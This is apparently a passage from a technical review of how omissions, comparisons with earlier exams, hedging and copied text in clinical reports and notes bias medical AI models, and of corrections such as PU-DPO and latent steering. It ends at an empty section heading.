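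$e(x)$ is difficult to estimate. Bekker and colleagues suggest that it may depend on only a few known characteristics. If it depended only on the patient's ward, developers could split the data by ward and treat omissions as random within each part. They would still need another assumption to estimate $\alpha$ in each part, for example that some X-rays show the finding beyond doubt. With many characteristics, the parts become too small, so Bekker and colleagues also propose estimating the classifier and the mention probabilities jointly by alternating between them.

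The referring doctor's question affects what a radiologist mentions, but a dataset of images and labels may not include that question. According to *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024), such data cannot be modeled unless the missing variables become available.

Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, write that a constant mention probability is "seldom met in practice". Their method also needs a confidence for each labeled case, which is the probability that the case really is positive and could come from the share of annotators who agree. The mention probability is the mention score divided by the confidence, $e(x) = P(S=1 \mid x)/P(Y=1 \mid x)$, so an enlarged heart mentioned in an intensive care report with a confidence of 1 and a mention score of 0.3 has a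 mention probability of 0.3. Kumagai and colleagues prove that the best ranking stays the same even if the confidences are inaccurate, as long as they put the cases in the right order.

Kumagai and colleagues suggest that existing classifiers could supply the confidences. This would not work in radiology if the classifier had been trained on report labels, because its confidence for the intensive care case would also be 0.3. The ratio would then be 1, and the method would estimate that radiologists mention every enlarged heart.

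### Correcting models that write reports

Kobayashi and colleagues apply the corrected loss to report-writing models in a method they call PU-DPO. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected.

For each X-ray, the model first writes a report. A separate language model then edits that report in two steps. It brings the statements about one finding into line with the clinician's report, and then produces two versions that differ in that finding only: $a^+$ mentions it and $a^-$ leaves it out. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the current model gives to a text and $\pi_0$ the probability that the starting model gave to it. The model's preference for mentioning the finding is

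$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(a^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(a^- \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\beta$ is a scaling constant. Ordinary DPO would prefer $a^+$ if the clinician mentioned the finding and $a^-$ if not, which teaches the model to copy omissions. PU-DPO puts $\sigma(z)$ into the corrected loss in place of the classifier's score.

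Kobayashi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a batch of 64 X-rays. The reports mention the finding for 32 of them, and an average of 6.4 more show it but have reports that omit it. The model's preference for mentioning the finding is 0.9 when it is present and 0.2 when it is absent. With perfect labels, training would push the model toward mentioning the finding on X-rays that show it with a strength of 0.06, and PU-DPO gives the same value. Under their formula for uncorrected DPO, the mentioned cases push toward a mention with a strength of 0.10, but the cases with omitted findings push away from it with a strength of 0.18, leaving a net push of 0.08 away from mentioning the finding.

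A radiologist checked 70 of the edited pairs, rated 69, and found 67 of those usable for training. But when the clinician had mentioned the finding, only 14 of 20 preferred reports were clinically correct. In the notes, the radiologist attributed the errors mainly to overstated certainty in the clinician's report, which the editing model was instructed to follow.

**Simulated omissions.** Kobayashi and colleagues first tested the method on CheXpert X-rays whose reports clearly affirmed or denied a finding, so they knew the truth. They then removed the finding from a random 10, 20 or 30 percent of the positive reports. They balanced the data so that $\alpha$ was 0.5, gave PU-DPO that value, and trained MedGemma, a medical vision-language model from Google. The table shows sensitivity on 5,000 test X-rays per finding.

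| Mentions removed | Effusion, DPO | Effusion, PU-DPO | Cardiomegaly, DPO | Cardiomegaly, PU-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

For pleural effusion, PU-DPO's sensitivity stayed at 0.76 to 0.77 at all three omission rates, and its specificity (the share of effusion-free X-rays that the model gets right) at 0.94 to 0.95. The paper describes a steady decline for uncorrected DPO, but that method's effusion figures recover at the 30 percent omission rate. The decline is clearer for cardiomegaly.

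Dr-DPO, a general method for noisy preferences, did not solve the problem. At 30 percent, its sensitivity for effusion was 0.63, lower than that of ordinary DPO. Dr-DPO gives less weight to pairs that are hard to fit, on the assumption that they are mislabeled, and it has no information about how many findings are missing.

These conditions were favorable because the omissions were random by design, $\alpha$ was known, and even the highest omission rate was lower than the rates the same team measured for atelectasis and cardiomegaly in real reports.

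The next experiment used the original reports from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and three starting models. The pairs covered seven subtypes: small effusions and mild atelectasis, each on the left, right or both sides, and mild cardiomegaly. Omissions had to be random within each subtype, but not across subtypes. The table gives sensitivity for effusion, atelectasis and cardiomegaly combined, on more than 40,000 test cases per dataset. The label "Reward" means reinforcement learning that rewards agreement with the clinician's report.

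| Dataset | Model | Before training | Imitation | Reward | DPO | PU-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | LLaVA-Rad | 0.726 | 0.658 | 0.734 | 0.773 | 0.793 |
| CheXpert | MedGemma | 0.816 | 0.658 | 0.837 | 0.827 | 0.849 |
| CheXpert | NV-Reason | 0.849 | 0.645 | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.847 |
| MIMIC-CXR | LLaVA-Rad | 0.678 | 0.648 | 0.697 | 0.772 | 0.825 |
| MIMIC-CXR | MedGemma | 0.833 | 0.628 | 0.810 | 0.861 | 0.874 |
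| MIMIC-CXR | NV-Reason | 0.867 | 0.625 | 0.845 | 0.879 | 0.889 |

Imitating the clinicians' reports lowered sensitivity in all six cases, by up to 24 percentage points, as expected from the formula. The reward gave mixed results, though Kobayashi and colleagues note that they used a fixed set of pre-written reports, which may understate what the method can do.

PU-DPO beat DPO in every row, but usually by only one or two points. Part of the gain came with more false alarms. For LLaVA-Rad on CheXpert, specificity fell from 0.890 before training to 0.847 with DPO and 0.817 with PU-DPO.

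This test cannot show whether the models recover omitted findings, because its labels cover only findings that the reports explicitly affirmed or denied. To test that, Kobayashi and colleagues used the 500 CheXpert studies with image labels from five radiologists. The reports omitted 102 enlarged hearts, 80 cases of atelectasis and 20 effusions. PU-DPO recovered more of the omitted findings than DPO overall, with a noticeable gain for atelectasis, but the sample was too small to establish consistent improvements on every measure.

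The correction, PU-DPO, recovered no more of the omitted cases of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) than DPO did, probably because radiologists had not omitted them at random. Kobayashi and colleagues used MedGemma's numerical summaries of the images to compare the 46 X-rays whose reports mentioned an enlarged heart with the 102 whose reports didn't. The two groups differed more than chance would explain ($p=0.016$). In the simulation, where the omissions were random, PU-DPO had raised sensitivity for cardiomegaly from 0.68 to 0.78.

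The test found no such difference for atelectasis ($p=0.98$) or effusion ($p=0.94$). That is weak evidence that the omissions were random, especially with only 20 omitted effusions. Jain and colleagues had suggested that radiologists often don't comment on atelectasis in intensive care, which would make those omissions depend on the ward as well.

Splitting findings into subtypes is a version of Bekker and colleagues' suggestion to correct each part of the data separately. But the subtypes describe the size and side of a finding, and the only heart subtype was mild cardiomegaly. If radiologists omit enlarged hearts mainly in intensive care, dividing the data by ward would be more useful. Kobayashi and colleagues say future work should address this dependence on patient context.

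### Estimating how common the finding is

The true $\alpha$ was known in the simulation, but developers have to estimate it for real reports. Kobayashi and colleagues estimated it in two ways, one of which used the image labels of the 500 test studies. Most developers would not have such labels, and the researchers also used them to measure the results.

The other, best-bin estimation, needs only the reports. It starts with a classifier that separates mentioned from unmentioned cases. For each possible cut-off, it divides the share of unmentioned cases that score above it by the share of mentioned cases that do. The lowest ratio is the estimated share of unmentioned cases that are really positive. For instance, if 5 percent of the unmentioned cases and 50 percent of the mentioned cases score above some cut-off, at most 10 percent of the unmentioned cases are positive. The bound is exact if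 no X-ray without the finding scores that high.

This reasoning again assumes random omissions. In the set of 1,000 X-rays, 880 reports don't mention an enlarged heart, and 80 of those patients (9.1 percent) have one. Most of the 80 are in intensive care and score 0.3. Only outpatients score above a cut-off of 0.5, and they make up 10 of the 880 patients whose reports don't mention the finding and 90 of the 120 whose reports do. Dividing the first share by the second gives an estimate of 1.5 percent instead of 9.1 percent, so the method would miss most of the hidden cases. The resulting $\alpha$ is 0.13 instead of 0.2, and the corrected loss would raise the intensive care scores only from 0.3 to 0.33.

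Underestimating $\alpha$ makes PU-DPO behave like ordinary DPO. In the effusion simulation with 20 percent of mentions removed, setting $\alpha$ to 0.4 instead of 0.5 lowered sensitivity from 0.76 to 0.69, the same as without the correction. Setting it to 0.6 raised sensitivity to 0.81 and lowered specificity from 0.95 to 0.93.

The paper's main text calls a low estimate the safe choice, but its appendix recommends erring on the high side. Which is better depends on whether a missed finding or a false alarm is worse, and the reports contain no information about that.

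### Learning image labels from report text

Jain and colleagues built VisualCheXbert, a labeler that reads a report and predicts what a radiologist would see in the image. It can sometimes label a finding that the report doesn't mention, because other statements in the report make that finding more likely. For example, they found that the odds of the image showing an enlarged cardiomediastinum were 2.1 times as high when the report mentioned edema (fluid in the lungs).

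Radiologists could not label hundreds of thousands of images for this purpose, so a vision model took their place:

1. Jain and colleagues trained an image classifier on the CheXpert dataset, using its report labels.
2. The classifier gave each X-ray in MIMIC-CXR a probability for each of 14 conditions.
3. They trained BERT, a language model, to predict those probabilities from the Impression of the matching report.
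4. They fitted a logistic regression that turns BERT's 14 outputs into a final label for each condition. This step used the radiologists' image labels for the 500 CheXpert test studies, and each study's label came from a regression fitted to the other 499.

VisualCheXbert reached an average F1 of 0.68 against the image labels, compared with 0.54 for the CheXpert labeler, a gain of 0.14 (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.17). It also agreed with the image readers better than did a radiologist who labeled the reports by hand. For cardiomegaly, F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.62.

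The gains were uneven. F1 for enlarged cardiomediastinum rose by 0.53, probably in part because the new labeler learned that this broad label applies whenever the heart is enlarged. The average gain for the other seven conditions was about 0.08. There was no clear change for edema, effusion or devices.

Much of the improvement also came from the radiologists' image labels rather than the vision model. When Jain and colleagues applied a logistic regression directly to the CheXpert labeler's output, without a vision model, average F1 was 0.65, compared with 0.61 for BERT without the final regression. A few hundred image labels therefore accounted for more of the gain than hundreds of thousands of machine-made ones, although those few hundred came from the same hospital as the test data.

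The vision model learned from report labels, so it probably learned how likely writers are to mention a finding as well as how to detect it. If it gives enlarged hearts in intensive care a score of 0.3, BERT learns to give low scores to reports that sound like they come from intensive care. Reporting habits also spread between hospitals, because the vision model was trained on Stanford's reports and then supplied the targets for X-rays from Boston. The vision model ranked cases well overall, with an AUC of 0.875 on the CheXpert test set, but this average doesn't show how well it did on particular wards.

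The final regression can correct some of this. It uses BERT's outputs for all 14 conditions, including devices, so it could learn to give less weight to a low cardiomegaly score when a patient has tubes and lines. Jain and colleagues did not report results by ward, so it isn't known whether it did. VisualCheXbert also labels each image from the report alone, so two patients with identical reports receive the same label even if only one has an enlarged heart.

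### False negatives in image-text matching

A related problem arises when vision-language models learn to match images with reports and some pairs are wrongly treated as mismatches. Researchers call these pairs false negatives, and two methods from 2026 try to reduce their harm.

*SentZero* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) breaks reports into single statements and simplifies them, so that "There is mild opacity in the bilateral lung base" also yields "There is opacity". If a statement from another patient's report also appears in the list from the image's own report, it counts the image and statement as a false negative pair. The paper compares four ways of handling such pairs. The table shows AUC for classification on ChestX-ray14 and the share of findings the model located correctly on two other datasets.

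| Handling of false negatives | ChestX-ray14, AUC | ChestX-Det10, located | MS-CXR, located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them as mismatches | 0.838 | 71.2% | 90.4% |
| Remove them from the loss | 0.833 | 69.2% | 89.8% |
| Relabel them as matches | 0.814 | 51.4% | 70.7% |
| Leave them, but pull the most relevant image regions toward the text | 0.839 | 73.2% | 92.2% |

The obvious corrections did worse than no correction on most benchmarks. Removing the false negatives lowered the result on five of seven, and relabeling them as matches lowered it on six. Yoon and colleagues conclude that changing the pair assignments can disrupt training. Their own method, in the last row, keeps the assignments and adds a small second loss. Each version ran with a single random seed, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the damage from relabeling is too large for noise to explain.

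None of the four versions deals with omissions. Yoon and colleagues identify a false negative only if both reports contain the statement. If an intensive care report doesn't mention the patient's enlarged heart, the statement "There is cardiomegaly" from another patient's report still counts as an ordinary mismatch for that X-ray.

Lian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Guided Noisy Negative Suppression for Zero-Shot Classification and Grounding*, do address this case. A language model reads each report and marks 41 findings as present, absent or unknown. For pairs from different patients, training then follows these rules:

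| Status in the two reports | Treatment in training |
|---|---|
| Both absent | Match |
| One present, one absent | Mismatch |
| Both present | Mismatch if the details conflict, such as left and right; otherwise ignored |
| Either one unknown | Ignored |

Under the last rule, training no longer pushes the intensive care X-ray away from "There is cardiomegaly". The full method located 65.6 percent of findings on ChestX-Det10, compared with 58.5 percent without the filtering or the search for conflicting details. Classification hardly changed, with AUC rising by 0.8 and 0.2 points on two datasets and falling by 0.2 on a third. Adding only the filtering made classification worse on two of the three datasets, which fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that removing pairs can do harm.

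The formula helps to explain when ignoring unmentioned findings should work. Consider a simple classifier that trains only on reports that affirm or deny a finding. Let $d(x)$ be the chance that a radiologist explicitly denies a finding that is absent, and write $P$ for $P(Y=1 \mid x)$. Again assuming no false statements, the classifier learns

$$\frac{e(x)P}{e(x)P + d(x)(1-P)}.$$

For an X-ray that clearly shows an enlarged heart, $P$ and the score are both 1, even if radiologists mention only 30 percent of such hearts. But the classifier also needs denials to learn what a normal X-ray looks like, and radiologists rarely write them for some findings, such as atelectasis. When $d(x)$ is that small, even an X-ray with a low chance of atelectasis gets a score close to 1.

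## Phrases that depend on information the model does not have

Reports also include statements that nobody could make from the image alone. A radiologist who writes that an effusion "has decreased" has looked at an earlier X-ray. A model trained on that sentence paired with only the new X-ray learns to describe a change it cannot detect.

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation*, trace such phrases to earlier images, past procedures, conversations between doctors, the radiologist's knowledge of the patient and the referring doctor's question. The question also affects which findings radiologists rule out. Among MIMIC-CXR reports that either said there was no pneumothorax or didn't mention one, 42.7 percent ruled it out when the referring doctor had brought it up, compared with 9.1 percent when the doctor hadn't. For fractures, the figures were 14.0 and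 0.3 percent. A model that receives only the image lacks the information to determine which reports on normal X-rays should include the words "no pneumothorax".

### How models learn to cite exams that don't exist

Comparisons with earlier exams are the most common of these statements. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "prior" and "stable", and found at least one in 76.3 percent of reports. This is an upper bound on the share of reports that use these keywords to make comparisons, because "change" can also describe the current image, as in "degenerative changes in the spine". The list also misses some comparisons because it lacks "new" and "resolved". Nguyen and colleagues used a different list and counted references to earlier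 studies in 52.6 percent of training reports.

An invented example shows how a model picks up the habit. Suppose 100 training X-rays look alike, all showing a mildly enlarged heart, and 60 of the patients had an earlier X-ray. The radiologist wrote "the heart is unchanged" for 54 of those 60, and "the heart is mildly enlarged" for the remaining 46 of the 100 patients.

1. The model receives the new image and the report, but not the earlier X-ray or any record of whether there was one. It can't separate the 60 patients from the other 40.
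2. Imitation training rewards the model for matching the frequencies in the reports. After "the heart is", it learns to give "unchanged" a probability of 54 percent.
3. A new patient has a first ever X-ray, which looks like the other 100. The model again gives "unchanged" 54 percent. If the software always picks the likeliest word, it writes "unchanged" every time.
4. That word then becomes part of the model's input. In the training reports, "unchanged" often preceded phrases like "from the prior study", so the model is likely to add one.

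In general, let $z$ be what the writer knew beyond the image $x$. The model learns to give the next word $t$ the probability

$$p(t \mid x) = \sum_z p(t \mid x, z)\,p(z \mid x),$$

which is an average over everything the writer might have known. More reports would not tell the model which $z$ applies to a particular patient. The image does give some clues. A patient with several tubes has probably had other X-rays, so a model can learn when a comparison is likely without learning whether anything changed.

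*Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a report that calls a pneumothorax "new from prior exam" when the input included no prior exam. Such a claim could mislead a doctor about how urgent the problem is. A false comparison can also take the place of a finding. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that "cardiac size is unchanged" doesn't tell the reader whether the heart is abnormal. In the invented example, the model stops reporting the enlarged heart.

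### Removing the comparisons

In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) found references to earlier exams in 43.0 percent of the reports written by their model, RadTex. The table shows how often models wrote such references with and without repairs. Each team used its own word list, so the rows are not comparable.

| Study | Repair | Without | With |
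|---|---|---|---|
| Quigley and colleagues | Delete sentences from the training reports | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Delete words from the training reports | 75.6% | 51.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Rewrite the training reports | 32.2% | 18.5% |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Imitate rewritten reports | 51.6% | 56.0% |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Train the model to prefer rewritten reports to the originals | 51.6% | 20.9–27.4% |
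| Kang and colleagues | Supply earlier exams and other context in training (Findings) | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Kang and colleagues | The same (Impression) | 43.8% | 25.8% |

The figures in the second and third rows come from Nguyen and colleagues, whose count includes other unsupported statements, such as recommendations. The two systems in the second row also use different networks, so the deletions may not explain the whole difference between them.

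Quigley and colleagues removed every sentence in which their software found a reference to an earlier exam, then retrained RadTex. The references fell by 99.8 percent, but the clinical score, an F1 based on CheXpert labels, also fell by 4.0 percent. This is probably because a sentence like "the right effusion has decreased since the prior exam" also reports an effusion, so deleting it omits that finding.

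The 99.8 percent figure is inflated because the same software chose the deletions and counted the references that remained. A sample report from the final model still describes part of the chest as "stable in appearance" and mentions a "residual right pleural effusion". The deletions slightly improved the part of the model that processes images. When Quigley and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of it, AUC was 0.793 with the references removed and 0.787 with them present.

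Ramesh and colleagues edited 103 reports by hand and used them to train a language model that marks each word to keep or remove. Running it on all of MIMIC-CXR cut the keyword count by 68 percent. They then used the edited reports to train CXR-ReDonE, which assembles a report from existing reports or sentences that match the image. On an expert-edited test set, it scored slightly better than the same system trained on the original reports.

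This method keeps more findings but damages some sentences. One became "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours", with no verb. In another, the clinician had written that an abnormality might be due to "post-radiation changes" but that the cancer could have returned. The software deleted the harmless explanation, probably because of the word "changes", and kept only the possible return of the cancer.

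Ramesh and colleagues also had GPT-3 rewrite the sentences. Deletion matched the hand-edited reports better than rewriting did (F1 of 0.84 versus 0.56). However, this F1 compares which words each method removed, so a correct rewrite that uses different words scores lower.

Nguyen and colleagues had a language model turn "new large right pneumothorax" into "large right pneumothorax", and "resolved opacities" into "no opacities". Both rewrites keep the information about the current image. But "heart size is stable" can't be rewritten this way, because a stable heart can be normal or enlarged. Banerjee and colleagues had GPT-4 delete lines like this. Ramesh and colleagues had a radiologist and two medical students replace such lines in their test set with a description of the heart. Doing the same for hundreds of thousands of training reports would be expensive.

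GPT-4 removed only about 60 percent of the references to earlier exams in Banerjee's training reports, leaving about 1.2 lines per report that mentioned them. A model trained on the rewritten reports wrote 1.28 such lines per report and cited earlier exams about as often as before. These counts suggest that the model was simply imitating the references that remained, though Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone can't solve the problem.

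DPO worked better. It used the original report as the rejected text and the rewritten one as the preferred text, and it reduced these lines by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. The setting with the largest reduction also appeared to make the reports less accurate. Experts who checked 33 of its reports found major errors in 85 percent, compared with 64 percent for the original model.

The methods above discourage comparisons even when an earlier image is available. Kang and colleagues instead trained MedGemma with additional views, the referring doctor's question, details of the imaging technique, and up to two earlier exams and their reports. The model can then link "unchanged" to an exam in its input, so it learns something closer to $p(t \mid x, z)$ than to the average.

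For the results in the table, they withheld all this context at test time. The model trained with context wrote about half as many reports with false comparisons as the one trained without it, even though the training reports still contained comparisons. It still made many false comparisons, perhaps because radiologists had consulted exams that the model didn't receive.

The drawback is that the hospital has to supply the same context when it uses the model. For the Impression, a model trained and tested without context had an F1 score of 52.7 for clinical findings, and one trained and tested with context scored 57.1. A model trained with context but tested without it scored 51.6.

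Text that mentions an earlier exam can't replace the exam. When Nguyen and colleagues added the referring doctor's question to the input of a model trained on rewritten reports, the share of reports with unsupported statements rose from 12.8 to 18.5 percent. Some of these questions mention earlier exams, and the model probably repeats those mentions. *CCD* (2025) reports that adding the comparison section of the clinician's report to a model's prompt lowered the model's scores, because the section often describes changes that the current image doesn't show.

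**Steering the model as it writes.** Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, object that cleaning the training data permanently removes a model's ability to make valid comparisons. Their method leaves the training alone and changes the model's internal state during writing:

1. They run the model on pairs of reports, one with comparisons and one without, and record the difference in its internal numbers.
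2. A language model sorts the findings by type of comparison, such as "improved" or "worsened", and the researchers extract the main direction of difference for each type.
3. They adjust these directions so that they don't overlap, then average them. The medical content should largely cancel out, leaving the habit of comparing.
4. While the model writes, software pushes its internal state away from that direction. Developers can turn this off when an earlier image is available.

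When the method was applied to BiomedGPT, a classifier's score for references to earlier exams fell from 0.237 to 0.189, and F1 for clinical findings rose from 0.224 to 0.321. The same method made the classifier's score slightly worse on a smaller model and had no effect on LLaVA-Med. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of effect to LLaVA-Med's design, but its reports contained almost no comparisons with earlier exams to begin with, so there was little to suppress.

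The steered reports can also lose findings. In one sample, the ordinary output included effusions, edema, severe cardiomegaly and pacemaker leads, while the steered output was only "mild pulmonary edema with bilateral pleural effusions." The steered version's F1 was higher, probably because the clinician's summary didn't mention the heart either. In another sample, steering removed edema that the clinician had reported.

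### Findings carried forward from earlier exams

Reports stripped of comparisons can still contain findings that the writer knew about from elsewhere. In the 500 studies that Jain and colleagues examined, the reports recorded edema as present in 49 cases where the image readers did not see it, in addition to the 65 pleural effusions. The reverse happened in only 26 cases of edema. One summary began with "decreased pulmonary edema". Its writer was comparing the X-ray with an earlier exam, but the image readers had only the new X-ray and marked edema as absent. Rewriting this as "pulmonary edema" would keep the disputed label and delete the hint that the edema may be too faint to see.

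The image readers found no effusion in 396 studies, but the reports recorded one in 16 percent of these. A model that learned from such reports would give images without a visible effusion an average score of about 0.16, even if it could recognize effusions perfectly.

The report may still be right about the patient. A faint shadow means little by itself, but a radiologist who saw a large effusion there the day before can recognize what remains of it. Earlier exams may also have helped report writers find fractures. In 21 cases only the report writer recorded a fracture, and in 3 cases only the image readers did. For pneumothorax, the counts were 13 and 1.

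Knowing a patient's history can also mislead. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work on framing bias, in which how someone presents the history influences the diagnosis. They also found that report writers had carried some diagnoses of edema forward from a patient's earlier studies. Jain and colleagues did not check the disputed cases against CT or another independent test, so nobody knows how many of the 65 effusions were real.

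The better label therefore depends on the model's task and input. If the task is to decide whether the patient has an effusion, and the model also receives the earlier images, the report label is often better. For a model that receives a single image, the image label is safer, because when the evidence for a report label is in another exam, the model can only predict the label from features that tend to accompany the finding, such as a drainage tube.

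### Hedged wording

Some phrases depend on information that the radiologist didn't have either. "Cannot exclude mild interstitial pulmonary edema" might mean that the image is poor, the signs are faint, or the answer depends on the patient's symptoms. In one summary in Li's samples, infection "cannot be excluded in the appropriate clinical setting". The referring doctor, who knows whether the patient has a fever, may be able to settle the question, but a model trained only on the image and report never receives the answer.

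How developers count the CheXpert labeler's "uncertain" labels matters most for findings that radiologists often hedge. In Jain's comparison of report labels with image labels, F1 for atelectasis was 0.23 if all uncertain labels counted as wrong and 0.60 if all counted as right. F1 for medical devices was 0.86 either way.

A hedge about one finding can be good evidence for another. The odds that an image showed a lung opacity (a pale area) were 7.9 times as high when the report was uncertain about edema, and 2.9 times as high when it was uncertain about atelectasis. In many of these cases, the writer had probably seen a pale area and was unsure only of its cause.

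Jain's logistic regression on the CheXpert labeler's output can use such hints. It raised F1 for atelectasis from 0.52 to 0.63 but lowered it for edema from 0.53 to 0.47, compared with the better of two fixed rules (treating every uncertain label as present, or every one as absent). The method also corrects for omissions, so the gain for atelectasis isn't due only to better interpretation of hedged phrases.

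Models that write reports learn to hedge by imitation, just as they learn to compare. If a model writes "cannot exclude edema", the phrase mainly reflects how often radiologists wrote it about similar images, and they did so partly because of the patient's history and their own caution. The phrase is therefore not a reliable measure of the model's confidence.

Scoring rules can also discourage hedging. Li and colleagues counted uncertain findings as absent. Under that rule, a model that writes "possible edema" gets no credit when the clinician affirmed edema, and a model that affirms edema is marked wrong when the clinician wrote "possible edema", even if the patient has edema.

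## Copied text, care routines and unequal descriptions of patients

Imaging reports are a small part of what clinicians write. A patient's electronic health record also holds admission notes, daily progress notes, nursing notes, laboratory results and diagnosis codes. Hospitals now run language models on these records to answer doctors' questions, summarize a stay or predict who will need readmission. Clinicians write the notes for other purposes. They copy text from earlier notes, record mostly what they had a reason to check, and describe some groups of patients differently from others.

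### How much of a note is copied

Most record systems require a new note for every visit and every day in hospital. Much about a patient stays the same from day to day, so clinicians often copy an earlier note and edit it. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined all 104 million notes that staff of the University of Pennsylvania's health system wrote from 2015 to 2020. They counted a word as duplicated if it was in a ten-word sequence that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Duplicates made up 50.1 percent of all words, and the share rose from 33.0 percent in 2015 notes to 54.2 percent in 2020 notes. Just under half of the duplicated text came from a different author's note.

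Other researchers have defined copied text differently. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* compared each note with the same author's previous note on the patient. *CARE* (2026), a study of medical summarization, counted nearly identical sentences within one hospital admission. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, review several earlier counts, including one that used the record system's log of where text came from.

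| Notes | What counted as repeated | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All notes in one health system, 2015–2020 | A ten-word run found earlier in the patient's record | 50.1% of words |
| Outpatient progress notes, 2018 | Words in the same order as in the author's last note | 58.8% of words (median) |
| 23,630 inpatient progress notes | Text that the system logged as copied | 46%, plus 36% from templates |
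| 500 hospital admissions | A sentence nearly identical to an earlier one in the same admission | 19.9% of sentences |

In the 23,630 inpatient notes, the named author had written only 18 percent of the text.

A copied statement can stay in the record after it is no longer true. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* gives the symptom list and the physical examination as examples. If a doctor hears crackling in a patient's lungs on Monday and copies that sentence into each day's note through Thursday, Thursday's note describes crackling even if the lungs have cleared. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that a copied error can spread until nobody can correct every copy. The duplication counts don't show how often this happens, because they measure repetition and not accuracy.

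Steinkamp and colleagues nevertheless call copying text a rational response to badly designed software. Few clinicians have time to read a whole record, and copying an important fact into the latest note keeps it visible. A ban on copying would leave the same information scattered across dozens of short notes.

### What copied text does to a model

Repeating a fact gives it more weight in training. The training penalty for a language model is a sum over words, so a sentence that clinicians copied into 30 notes enters the sum 30 times. Suppose 100 patients have breast cancer and two of them also have glaucoma, an unrelated eye disease. Those two have 100 notes each, all repeating both diagnoses, and the other 98 have five notes each, all mentioning only breast cancer. Then 200 of the 690 notes that mention breast cancer also mention glaucoma. A model that treats each note as separate evidence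 learns a 29 percent rate of glaucoma among breast cancer patients, although the actual rate is 2 percent.

The diseases in this example come from a real case, though the numbers are invented. *Redundancy-Aware Topic Modeling for Patient Record Notes* describes a topic model, a statistical method that groups words which tend to occur in the same documents. A few patients with unusually many notes had both breast cancer and glaucoma, and their notes skewed the topics that the standard version produced. Versions that accounted for the copying produced better topics, and the best one kept all the text and modeled the repetition explicitly. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* confirmed in controlled experiments that duplication biases both topic models and searches for words that occur together.

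Repetition seems to do less harm when large language models read notes without being trained on them. Cahoon and colleagues built a program called TRACE that deletes template text and all but the first copy of each repeated passage. It removed 47.3 percent of the text from the notes of 1,000 randomly chosen patients at Stanford. In separate groups of patients, the researchers compared models that used the original notes with models that used the shortened ones. Average F1 changed by between −0.009 and +0.004 for extracting facts such as a patient's other diseases, and F1 changed by between −0.011 and +0.018 for predicting outcomes such as survival or readmission. Shortening the notes made little difference to accuracy but greatly reduced computing costs.

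These averages are weak evidence about outdated statements in particular. TRACE keeps the first copy of a passage, so Monday's report of crackling lungs stays in the record under Monday's date, and a model that reads the shortened notes at least has the date when the doctor heard the crackling. Dates matter more when a model has to follow a patient's changing condition. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports that removing repeated text helped a model that learns decisions about mechanical ventilation.

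AI tools now write some of the notes, and their text may do more harm than copied human text. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) used 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, an intensive care dataset that predates AI-written notes. A language model read each patient's notes and wrote the section of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. The researchers then added redundant text, which made up as much as half of the final record, and had the model write that section again.

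Copied human text and template text made little difference to the models' output, but AI-written summaries of the earlier notes, inserted in the same places and at the same lengths, made it worse. When inserted text made up half the record, another language model rated accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with copied snippets. This effect is modest, about half as large as the variation between repeated runs, but the output's textual similarity to the clinician's own summary, by one measure, fell for all seven models.

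Liu and colleagues also had the AI rephrase copied human notes without changing their content. The rephrasing did no measurable harm, so the problem lay in the content of the AI summaries rather than their wording. One possible reason is that a summary contains only part of the original information, and a model that reads it may repeat the same selection and omissions.

In a second experiment, the researchers added a diagnosis that was not in the record and worded it as an open possibility. AI tools could introduce such a diagnosis by misreading a note. For example, a doctor may mention that a cancer is unlikely to have returned, only because the patient keeps asking whether it has, and a tool may then list its return as a possibility under investigation. The main model repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6 percent of its summaries when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main disease,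 and in 16.1 percent when it rarely does. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5 to 31.2 percent.

The models almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility rather than a confirmed disease, but it could still affect care. A clinician reviewed 24 cases and judged that 14 of the additions were truly unsupported possibilities. Seven of those 14 reappeared in the summary, and five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Standard quality scores did not detectably change. Because Liu and colleagues planted the diagnoses themselves, the experiment measures how far such errors spread, not how often AI tools make them.

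### Records follow clinicians' suspicions

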